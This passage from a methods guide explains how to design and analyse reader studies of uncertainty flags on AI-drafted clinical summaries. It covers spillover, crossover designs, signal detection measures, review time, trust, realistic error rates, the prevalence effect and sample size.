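A study that compares different levels of recall should also keep the number of false flags constant, because false flags may affect how many unflagged errors readers find. In the experiment by Poller and colleagues, the radiologist found fewer of the unmarked abnormalities when there were more false marks. However, that radiologist had to ignore all marked areas and search only the rest, which is not how clinicians normally use such software.

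### Choosing the control groups

The basic control is a summary without flags, which researchers need to calculate both the benefit of a flag and spillover. Its text and the reader's access to the patient's record must match the flagged condition. Mei and colleagues compared their tool with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. This comparison shows what the tool's extra features add, but not whether either display is better than plain text.

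Perfect flags mark every planted error and no correct sentence. Testing them shows how much clinicians could gain from ideal software. If clinicians still miss many errors, the problem lies in how they respond to flags, and a more accurate detector may not help much. Perfect flags cannot be used to measure spillover, because they leave no planted error unflagged. Clinicians who see them may also learn to trust every flag, so it is better not to mix perfect and imperfect flags in one session.

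Randomly placed flags test whether the flags' location matters. If researchers place four flags at random on the 20 sentences of the invented summary, each error has a 20% chance of being flagged, and on average 10% of the flags will mark an error. If clinicians caught 50% of errors without flags, 57% with random flags and 60% with the detector's flags, most of the benefit would come from having flags at all, perhaps because they make clinicians read more slowly. Clinicians may soon notice that random flags are useless, so researchers should also check whether the effect fades during the session.

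Source links help clinicians check a sentence without suggesting which sentence to check. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested such links with 46 clinicians and medical students. Clicking a sentence in an AI-generated summary opened the original note beside the summary, with the best-matching sentence highlighted. Participants gave the interface a mean usability score of 86 out of 100. They liked being able to verify the statements that mattered to them, and said the text was easier to read without permanent markers. But the patient charts were synthetic, and the study had no planted errors or comparison group and did not measure how many errors participants found.

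A link also does not prove that a sentence is correct. The software linked to the source sentence most similar in meaning and labeled the match "verified" if the similarity was at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. A sentence with the wrong apixaban dose would probably pass, since it differs from the correct one by a single number. Clinicians would miss the discrepancy if they took the link itself as evidence instead of clicking on it.

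*HoT* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. In the study, 63 students judged LLM answers to math and reading questions, either as plain text or with highlights on the facts that supported the answer. With highlights, the students took nearly 25% less time but were more inclined to believe an answer was right.

Many products will offer both source links and flags. If researchers compare such a product with plain text, they cannot tell which feature caused any difference. They can avoid this by giving everyone source links and varying only the flags, or by testing four versions: plain text, links alone, flags alone, and both.

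When the flags appear is another condition to keep constant or vary deliberately. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer targets overall when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks appeared immediately.

### Crossover and parallel-group designs

In a crossover design, each clinician works both with and without flags. Researchers can then compare each clinician's performance under the two conditions, so differences in skill matter less and the study needs fewer clinicians. Bedi and colleagues used only three clinicians, who completed 38 reviews without the software's help and 37 with it, in random order.

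The drawback of testing the same clinicians under more than one condition is carry-over, when one condition affects behavior in the next. A clinician who sees the same summary twice may remember an error. Even with new patients, clinicians may have learned what the planted errors look like, or become used to relying on the software to direct their attention.

Ciatto and colleagues had the radiologists read first without marks, then again with marks one to two weeks later. They did not expect memory to cause major bias, because the radiologists read quickly and remembering an image does not necessarily improve judgment. But because the marked reading always came second, the study cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of a second look.

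The usual solution is to have half the clinicians start with flags and half without. This balances the general effects of practice and fatigue, but it does not remove carry-over that occurs in only one direction. Suppose clinicians catch 50% of certain errors in plain summaries if they have never seen flags, but only 40% if they have just worked with flags and lost the habit of checking everything. The average detection rate without flags is then 45%. If clinicians catch 30% of these errors when flags appear elsewhere, the estimated spillover will be −15 percentage points instead of −20.

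The three-version design above is also a crossover, so the order of its summaries matters. Versions A and B can alternate freely because clinicians cannot tell them apart. The plain summaries should form a separate block, which half of the clinicians read before the flagged summaries and the rest read after them. Researchers can also compare the groups on their first block alone, before any carry-over between blocks.

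In a parallel-group design, each clinician works in only one condition. This avoids carry-over between conditions but requires more clinicians, because chance differences in skill between the groups can hide an effect of the flags or be mistaken for one. *HoT* randomly assigned each student to see only one type of answer.

Random assignment of readers is important. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers examine mammograms with the CAD software's output. After unexpected results, they recruited 19 different readers to examine the same images without it. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, especially cancers the software had missed. Because the two groups came from separate studies rather than being randomly assigned, some of the difference could be due to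 the readers themselves.

### Calculating the net change

The formula 0.4r − 0.3(1 − r) from the opening example is a special case of a more general one, in which r is again flag recall. With flags shown, clinicians detect a share df of the flagged errors and a share du of the unflagged ones. For the same two sets of errors in summaries without flags, the shares are d0f and d0u. The overall detection rate with flags is

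r × df + (1 − r) × du

and without flags it is

r × d0f + (1 − r) × d0u

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the net change:

r(df − d0f) − (1 − r)(d0u − du)

The first term is the gain on flagged errors, and the second is the loss on unflagged ones. If spillover is positive, the loss is negative and adds to the total. The two baselines, d0f and d0u, are separate because a detector may flag the easier errors.

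Suppose both baselines are 0.5. With a good detector, r is 0.8, and clinicians catch 80% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged ones:

0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) − 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.24 − 0.04 = +0.20

Overall detection rises from 50% to 70%. With a weaker detector, r is 0.5, and clinicians catch 60% of flagged errors and again 30% of unflagged ones:

0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05

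Detection falls to 45%, even though clinicians catch more of the flagged errors than before.

Using the formula to predict what would happen with a better detector is risky, because raising r while keeping the other values constant assumes that clinicians would not change how they read. If they notice that the software rarely misses an error, they may check unflagged text even less, and du would fall. Researchers have to measure detection again at each level of recall.

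The gain also depends on whether the software and the clinician tend to miss the same errors. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studies this in mammography by modeling the reader and the software as one system. In the formula, d0f is high for a detector that flags mostly what clinicians would find anyway.

The rule for counting detections can hide the loss entirely. If a radiologist found a cancer without the software's printouts, Ciatto and colleagues counted it as found with them too, because the software was meant only to add findings. By this rule, detections rose by 58, from 190 to 248 of 589 readings, or about 10 percentage points. But radiologists suspected the cancers that the software had not marked in only 31 readings with the printouts, down from 77 without them. Subtracting this drop of 46 leaves a net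 gain of at most 12 readings, or 2 percentage points.

### Weighting errors by severity

The formula counts every error equally, although a wrong dose of a blood thinner can do more harm than a wrong date. To account for this, researchers can give each error a weight. If flagged errors have an average weight of wf and unflagged ones an average weight of wu, and severity is unrelated to the size of the gain or loss within each set, the weighted net change is

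[r × wf × (df − d0f) − (1 − r) × wu × (d0u − du)] / [r × wf + (1 − r) × wu]

In the example with the good detector, the gain was 0.24 and the loss 0.04. If the unflagged errors are on average ten times as serious as the flagged ones, the weighted loss becomes 0.40. The numerator is then −0.16, and dividing by 2.8 gives a net change of about −0.06. The net change is negative whenever the unflagged errors are more than six times as serious. In the example with the weaker detector, the net change switches from negative to positive if the flagged errors are more than twice as serious as the unflagged ones.

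If the gain or loss in detection varies with the severity of the error, averages can mislead. The flags might help clinicians catch many minor errors but make them miss the one dangerous error in the same set. In that case, researchers should multiply the change in detection for each error by its severity weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight.

The weights need a written standard. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the importance of the same clinical details without a written standard, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, although the models and some of the details were also different. Sorting errors into "critical" and "minor" does not determine whether a critical error counts three times as much as a minor one or thirty times. Researchers should fix the weights before they see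 the results and report the ratio at which the conclusion would reverse.

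## Measuring detection, false alarms, review time and trust

A clinician reviewing the invented discharge summary might correct the apixaban dose, query a potassium result that was right, finish in four minutes and report high trust in the software. A reader study can record all four outcomes, but one may improve while another gets worse.

### Detection

Researchers can measure detection by asking clinicians to mark errors, by recording the edits clinicians make, or by checking whether the errors are still in the signed summary. The table shows how these measures can give different results for sentence 12, which lists the dose as 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg.

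| What the clinician does | Noticed the error? | Edited the sentence? | Wrong dose gone from the signed text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the medication list and writes 5 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubts the dose, means to phone the pharmacy, and signs | Yes | No | No |
| Doubts the dose and changes it to 10 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the new dose is also wrong |
| Deletes the sentence to shorten the summary | No | Yes | Yes, but the dose is now missing |
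| Sees a flag on the dose and signs anyway | No | No | No |

Marks show which passages a clinician doubted, including those the clinician would not have edited. But clinicians who are asked to mark errors know that there are errors to find, so they proofread the summary instead of reviewing it as they normally would. Instructions can greatly change how people read. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students read short patient cases at 202 words a minute when reading for comprehension and at 471 when skimming for the gist. A busy clinician who wants to sign a summary may read more like the skimmers, and so would probably catch fewer errors at work than in a marking task. The task may also hide negative spillover, because clinicians looking for errors have a reason to check the unflagged sentences too.

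A detection should count only if the clinician marks the right sentence for the right reason. A clinician might mark a sentence that contains a planted error for an unrelated reason, such as that it does not explain why the patient takes apixaban. Researchers should therefore ask for a short reason with each mark, and someone who does not know whether the clinician saw flags should judge whether that reason matches the planted error.

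Recording edits lets a study give clinicians a more natural instruction, such as "Review this draft and sign it when it is ready." But an edit can remove an error that the clinician never noticed. For example, one of the three clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which could remove errors in this way.

The correct version of each passage makes it possible to estimate how often this happens. Suppose the wrong dose disappears from 55% of signed summaries, and the correct dose disappears from 10% of the summaries that contained it. If accidental removal is equally common in both versions and unrelated to noticing the error, the share of clinicians who noticed the wrong dose is

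(0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.50

Noticing an error and correcting it are also different skills. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes an earlier experiment that scored them separately. Readers were worse at both noticing and correcting errors of meaning than spelling mistakes. Most errors planted in clinical summaries are errors of meaning.

The signed text is the closest of these measures to what matters for the patient, because the next doctor sees only that version. An assessor who does not know which summaries had flags can check whether each planted error is still there and whether the clinician has introduced new ones. To learn why an error disappeared, researchers also need the edit log and a short interview. The interview should come after the last summary, since earlier questions would reveal the study's purpose.

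Whichever measure researchers choose, they must not count a flag on the screen as a detection by the clinician. If the software flags the wrong dose and the clinician signs without changing it, the error still reaches the next doctor. Clicking to dismiss a flag should not count as a detection either. Bedi and colleagues' main outcome, "assisted coverage", counted an omission as found if either the clinician or the software had marked it, although they also reported the clinicians' own marks. A combined measure favors the software because the comparison summaries have no flags to count.

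### False alarms and signal detection theory

A false alarm occurs when a clinician challenges a correct passage, whereas a false flag occurs when the software highlights one. Clinicians who challenge more text will catch more errors even if they are no better at distinguishing errors from correct text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory separates these two abilities. It assumes that each sentence raises some doubt in the reader, and that wrong sentences raise more doubt on average than correct ones. The reader challenges a sentence when the doubt exceeds a level called the criterion. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the doubts about wrong and correct sentences are, and *response bias* is how readily the reader challenges text of either kind. As *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* points out, "sensitivity" in medicine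 means the hit rate, so it is safer to refer to the first quantity by its symbol, d' (pronounced "d-prime").

The hit rate H is the share of wrong sentences that the reader challenges, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d' of 0 means the reader cannot tell wrong sentences from correct ones. Response bias, c, is lower when the reader is more willing to challenge text. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of high and low values.

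Suppose a study obtains one of two results with flags:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without flags | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| With flags, result A | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| With flags, result B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

The hit rate rises by 20 percentage points in both results. In result A, d' barely changes, so clinicians catch more errors only by challenging more text. In a summary with 2 wrong and 18 correct sentences, they would catch 1.4 errors instead of 1.0 but also challenge 2.3 correct sentences instead of 0.9. In result B, clinicians get better at telling wrong sentences from correct ones.

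Result A might still be worth having if missed errors are dangerous and false alarms take only a minute each. But a hospital might get the same benefit without any software by asking clinicians to query more. Stanislaw and Todorov use an example from industry to show why the distinction matters. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes. The remedies that factories adopted for this would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause.

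*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a check for response bias. Analysts became more accurate after training, and d' rose by 0.36, while the shift in c was small and not statistically significant. The check was needed because the training session showed 50 AI-generated images but only 7 real ones, which might have taught analysts to answer "AI" more often.

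Uncertainty flags further complicate the use of d', because they can raise it without any judgment by the clinician. A clinician who challenges all four flagged sentences in the invented summary and reads nothing else would catch one of the two errors and challenge 3 of the 18 correct sentences, which gives a d' of about 0.97. That score comes entirely from the software's flags, since the clinician did not distinguish errors from correct sentences among the flagged text. Researchers should therefore calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for flagged and unflagged text, and compare them with the rates for the same sentences in summaries without flags.

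False alarms can also help explain negative spillover. Suppose clinicians catch 50% of certain errors in plain summaries, with 5% false alarms, but only 30% when flags appear elsewhere in the summary. If they read the unflagged text as carefully as before but challenge it only when they have stronger doubts, d' stays the same and false alarms fall to about 1.5%. If they skip 40% of the unflagged sentences and read the rest as usual, false alarms fall only to 3% and d' drops to about 1.36. A study would need well over a thousand readings of correct sentences to distinguish these two explanations reliably, because they differ by only 15 false alarms per thousand readings.

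A clinician who catches every error or raises no false alarms has an infinite z value, and this will happen often when each clinician sees only a few errors. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct sentences. The formula for d' assumes that doubts about wrong and correct sentences follow normal curves of equal width. Researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers, but they can if they ask clinicians to rate how sure they are that each sentence is wrong.

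Omissions need separate scoring because a summary has no fixed number of places where something could be missing. Radiology has a similar problem when readers can mark any point on an image. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of CT scans, plotted the share of abnormalities that readers located against the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. For summaries, the equivalent of a false mark would be an unnecessary addition by the reader.

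### Review time

Total review time is the time spent reading the summary, searching the record and editing the text. Researchers can separate these by time-stamping each edit and each opening and closing of the record. If the summary and the record share a screen, researchers may need eye tracking to know which one the clinician is reading.

Suppose a review without flags takes six minutes, of which the clinician spends two reading the summary, three checking the record and one editing. With flags, the review takes four minutes because the clinician spends only one minute checking the record. If clinicians catch as many errors as before, they have saved time by avoiding unnecessary searches. But if the detection rate falls from 50% to 40%, they have saved time by checking less than they needed to. Over 100 summaries with two errors each, they would save 200 minutes and miss 20 more errors.

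Dividing errors caught by minutes spent would hide a drop in detection. Clinicians catch 1.0 error in six minutes without flags and 0.8 in four minutes with them, so errors caught per minute rise from 0.17 to 0.20 even though more errors reach patients. Researchers should report time and detection side by side, and count a shorter review as a benefit only if detection has not fallen by more than a limit they set beforehand.

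Checking can also use up the time that an AI draft was supposed to save. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Charts of the patient's data appeared beside the text to make checking easier. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no safety-critical problems, but the review took about as long as writing a report by hand. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox" because physicians responsible for a report must verify all of it, however accurate the draft is.

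The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The finding about time comes from the physicians' ratings, not from measured times. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant no change from writing by hand, they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on average, and one physician's average was 4.00. The pilot planted no errors, so it cannot show how thoroughly the physicians checked the drafts.

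Physicians' ratings of time savings can also differ from measured time. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients' charts with and without AI summaries. The summaries produced no statistically significant time saving, yet 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would improve speed. The study's explanation is that the test may have underestimated the summaries' value, since clinicians at work face interruptions and return to the same chart several times. That may be right, but showing it would require measuring time under those conditions.

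Studies should measure editing time separately because editing can be a large part of the work. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and notes that such measurements are uncommon. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports researchers' estimate that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than writing replies themselves.

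### Trust

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on how one expects a system to perform. Of the 140 studies they reviewed, 57 measured trust. Among these, 41 used clinicians' own ratings, 17 observed behavior, and only 6 measured whether trust matched the system's accuracy. Some studies used more than one method.

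A questionnaire might measure trust by asking clinicians to rate the statement "I trust the software's flags" from 1 to 5. Behavioral measures include how often they open a sentence's source or accept text unchanged. Behavior is better evidence of what happens to errors, but it also needs interpretation, because accepting a correct sentence unchanged is the right decision and a clinician can open a source without reading it.

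Trust is *well calibrated* when clinicians rely on the software where it is likely to be right and check or overrule it where it is likely to be wrong. In the invented summary, 25% of flagged sentences and about 6% of unflagged ones are wrong. A clinician with well-calibrated trust would check flagged sentences more often, but would not assume that all of them are wrong or that every unflagged sentence is correct. How much unflagged text to check would also depend on the harm an error could do, so an unflagged drug dose might be worth checking even at a 6% risk.

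Greater trust can lead to worse detection. Suppose clinicians rate their trust in the AI at 3.2 out of 5 after reading plain summaries and at 4.1 after reading summaries with flags. They like seeing which statements are uncertain. But with flags, they open the record for 15% of the unflagged sentences about follow-up, down from 40%, and catch an invented cardiology appointment 30% of the time instead of 50%. A study that relied on the trust ratings would report the flags as a success.

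In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, those who used generative AI for documentation reported verifying 70% of its output on average, and users with higher trust reported less complete verification. The result was exploratory and relied on self-reports. Less complete verification may reflect complacency, or experienced users may be concentrating on the passages most likely to be wrong. The survey could not distinguish these explanations, but a seeded-error study can, because researchers know whether the passages that clinicians skipped contained errors.

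Questionnaires still help explain behavior if they cover flagged and unflagged text separately. For example, researchers could ask clinicians how many of the 16 unflagged sentences in a typical summary they think are wrong, and compare the answers with the true number. Strong and colleagues recommend combining ratings, behavior and calibration.

### What to fix in advance

With so many possible measures, researchers could find one on which flags appear to help even if flags have no effect. If they test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Two reasonable scores for the same task can also lead to different conclusions. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), participants marked biased words in text, and the researchers scored them by both d' and F1, which combines recall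 and precision. Two of the tested displays improved F1, but only one of them, which highlighted biased wording, also improved d'.

Researchers should therefore choose a primary outcome, the result on which the study's conclusion will rest, before the first clinician begins. The best choice is the share of planted errors that clinicians correct before signing the summaries, compared between summaries with and without flags. Because this share can rise overall even if clinicians miss more of the unflagged errors, researchers should also require that the detection rate for unflagged errors fall by no more than a fixed margin, such as 5 percentage points. Flags would count as beneficial only if they raised the overall share and kept any fall within that margin. The flags in the opening example would fail because they cut detection of the invented appointment by 30 percentage points.

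The plan also has to define what counts as a correction. Changing the apixaban dose to 5 mg qualifies, but changing it to another wrong dose, such as 10 mg, does not. Deleting the sentence removes a false statement but leaves the next doctor without a dose, so it should count as a failure if the summary needs to include the dose. False alarms and review time can be secondary outcomes, and trust ratings and source clicks can help explain the results.

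## Error rates, sample size and participant workload

Researchers also have to decide what share of the summaries should contain an error, starting from how often real AI summaries are wrong. If every summary contains one, clinicians may search harder than they do at work, but if errors are as rare as in practice, clinicians have to read many correct summaries before the study has enough data.

### Measured error rates

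Published error rates use different units. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors by sentence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tried 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, each on 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, and 50 doctors compared the 450 resulting notes with the transcripts. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences (191 of 12,999) and found that the notes had left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590). These percentages cannot be added because their denominators differ. On average, each note contained about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and left out about 3.8 transcript sentences.

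Results differed widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. With one prompt, the LLM produced one major hallucination (one that could change the patient's diagnosis or management) in 25 notes. When the researchers had it extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major hallucinations.

In the emergency department study by Williams and colleagues, 10% of the 100 summaries written by GPT-4 contained an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission, and 33% had no error of any kind. Only 10% of the summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, were free of errors. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (2024), Williams, Bains and colleagues explain that many of GPT-4's hallucinations filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes. Others added standard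 follow-up advice that suited the patient but was not in the note. With these two kinds of hallucination excluded, 47% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reviewers found an average of 2.91 errors per LLM summary and 1.82 per physician summary, so summaries written without AI also contain errors.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines visit notes under more realistic conditions, in a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in 2024. Physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an ambient scribe had drafted from their own consultations. They reported omissions in 18% of these notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misused something that was actually said, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the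 patient's. These categories can overlap. The physicians usually rated a note within hours of the visit, but they could report only what they noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

The most recent figures come from the audit by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, or 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. Access to a patient record might have prevented some errors, such as invented names, but none of the scribes had it.

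### How the review standard changes the rate

The 31.3% also depends on what the audit counted as an error. An LLM proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. After two LLMs from different developers tried to refute each of these and a third settled their disagreements, 618 remained.

To see how much the instructions mattered, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model verified 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, although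 the notes and transcripts were the same.

The choice of model also mattered, but less. Under the strict instruction, the other model verified 17.8% of the proposed errors, which affected 54.8% of the notes.

Fox and colleagues do not treat either standard as correct. Clinicians may be closer to the lenient standard. Two clinicians between them judged 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected. Without knowing how the models had classified these items, the clinicians considered all 13 genuine errors. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have been inclined to agree that an item was an error.

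Researchers have to define what counts as an error before they can choose a realistic rate. They should apply the same definition to natural errors, because a summary that passes a strict review may still contain several things a clinician would reasonably correct.

### From sentences to summaries

A rate per sentence can look small until it is converted. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the share of 20-sentence summaries with at least one is

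1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Real errors may cluster, for example because one misunderstanding affects several sentences. In 100 summaries of 20 sentences each, a rate of 1.47% gives about 29 hallucinated sentences. If they always came in groups of three, only about 10 summaries would be affected.

Errors in the scribe audit were somewhat clustered within notes. The audit had 618 verified findings, or 1.09 per note. If these were scattered at random, about 67% of notes would have at least one, but only 31.3% did. Double counting explains part of the gap, because the audit searched each note 12 times and could report the same error more than once. One estimate puts the number of distinct errors at about 265, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random. Higher estimates imply more clustering.

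A study that plants exactly one error in every summary can therefore match the average error rate but not the distribution of errors across summaries. Clinicians who realize that each summary contains one error may also keep searching until they find it and then stop.

### The prevalence effect

The *prevalence effect* is people's tendency to miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with artificial images of baggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 images, total misses would fall from 35 out of 500 targets to 3 out of 10, although each target would be about four times as likely to be missed.

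Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

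The two settings differed in more than the rate of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect a patient, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them less careful. They also point out that an experiment varying only the cancer rate would be impractical, because radiologists would have to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory, and in the clinic they would notice a sudden surge of cancers.

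People can miss more targets without becoming worse at distinguishing them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence to report one, and their response bias (c in signal detection theory) was about 1.8 standard deviations higher. Their sensitivity (d'), which measures how well they distinguish targets, did not reliably change. The effect did not reliably differ between professionals and novices.

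The direction of the average shift is more certain than its size, which may be overestimated because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The mammography results fit this explanation only partly. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. Calculated from the averages, c rises from about −0.28 to 0.16, as expected, but d' also falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. These are rough calculations from pooled readings. They do not rule out that something other than the rarity of cancer, such as interruptions in the clinic, caused some of the misses.

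One kind of target can also be rare even when targets overall are common. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined a search task in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a clinician who corrects omissions every day might still overlook a wrong apixaban dose because that mistake almost never occurs.

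### Does the effect carry over to text?

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading explanation of the prevalence effect, in which searchers set one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. This gives reason to expect the effect in clinicians reviewing AI summaries, because signing many correct summaries could change both thresholds. A clinician might assume there was a good reason for an unusual dose, or stop opening the record to check follow-up appointments.

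Two experiments that did not involve clinicians also suggest that people adjust how much they check to how often they find something wrong. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants judged headlines in news feeds that were either mostly true or mostly false. They made more and faster errors on whichever type of headline was rarer, so people with a mostly true feed were more likely to accept a false headline. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd found that children aged 4 to 7 gathered more evidence before accepting a new claim if they had heard more false statements beforehand.

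The size of the effect in summaries is harder to predict. A cancer is visible somewhere in the mammogram, but a clinician may have to open the record to recognize a wrong dose. It is also unclear whether clinicians respond to the error rate per summary, the rate per sentence, or only the rate of errors they notice. If every 20-sentence summary contains one error, 100% of the summaries are wrong but only 5% of the sentences. With one error per 20 summaries, the rates are 5% and 0.25%.

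Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in response bias when participants learned after every decision whether it was right. Clinicians seldom get such feedback on a signed summary at work, so a study should not give it between summaries.

### The cost of a realistic error rate

Serious errors appear to be rare enough that a realistic study would need many summaries. In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of notes, or about 1 in 19, had an error that the physician rated 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. In the 100 LLM-written discharge summaries, reviewers found 6 errors that could cause permanent harm or worse. Asgari and colleagues found more, about one major hallucination for every five notes, but they used a broader definition. One serious error per 20 summaries is therefore a reasonable planning figure, although newer systems may make fewer.

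Suppose a study needs 200 *encounters*, meaning occasions on which a clinician reviews a summary with a serious error. If each review takes 11.4 minutes, an assumed figure, the total reviewing time in hours is

200 × 11.4 / (60 × errors per summary)

provided that no summary contains more than one. The table divides the work among ten clinicians:

| Serious errors | Reviews | Total hours | Hours per clinician |
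|---|---|---|---|
| One per summary | 200 | 38 | 3.8 |
| One per 5 summaries | 1,000 | 190 | 19 |
| One per 20 summaries | 4,000 | 760 | 76 |

At the realistic error rate, each clinician would spend almost two working weeks reviewing 400 summaries, 380 of them with no serious error. At one error per summary, each clinician could finish in half a day.

Labeling the errors in the summaries also takes time. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a study by the AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which labeling one LLM-written summary took a trained clinician 92 minutes on average. At that rate, if all ten clinicians read the same 20 summaries, one person could label the set in about 31 hours. Labeling 400 summaries would take about 613 hours, and having a second person label them too would double that. The researchers proposed using Mendel's software for a first pass.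 It found some hallucinations that human experts had missed, but also tended to report too many.

A high error rate also makes the flags look better than they would in practice. In the invented example, the software flags half of the errors and one in six correct sentences. With one error per summary, about 1 flag in 7 would mark an error. With one error per 20 summaries, the same software would produce about 133 false flags for every correct one. Flags on minor errors would improve this ratio somewhat, but clinicians might still learn to ignore the flags. A study with an error in every summary could not detect this change in behavior, even if its software had the same recall and the same rate of false flags on correct text.

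### Why 200 encounters are not 200 independent observations

If ten clinicians each read the same 20 summaries, each containing one error, the study has 200 encounters between a clinician and an error. But a careful clinician tends to catch more of the errors, and all ten clinicians tend to catch an obvious error. The results therefore contain less information than 200 encounters that each involved a different clinician and a different error.

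Clinicians seem to vary a lot in how they handle drafts. In the UC Davis pilot, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty and writing style, and physicians can rewrite a draft without catching its errors. Still, it would be unwise to assume that ten clinicians are interchangeable.

The loss of information can be calculated. With R readers and C errors, the uncertainty in the average detection rate is approximately

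SE² = Vr/R + Vc/C + Ve/(R × C)

where SE is the standard error, Vr is the variance between readers, Vc is the variance between errors (or cases), and Ve is the remaining variance. If clinicians catch 50% of errors on average, the total variance is 0.25. Say that 10% of it comes from differences between readers and 20% from differences between errors. With ten readers and 20 errors, the standard error is about 7.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 independent observations. The study is about as informative as one with 43 independent observations.

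Adding readers reduces the standard error, but it would stay above 5 points even with unlimited readers because the study has only 20 seeded errors. It is usually better to add both readers and seeded errors.

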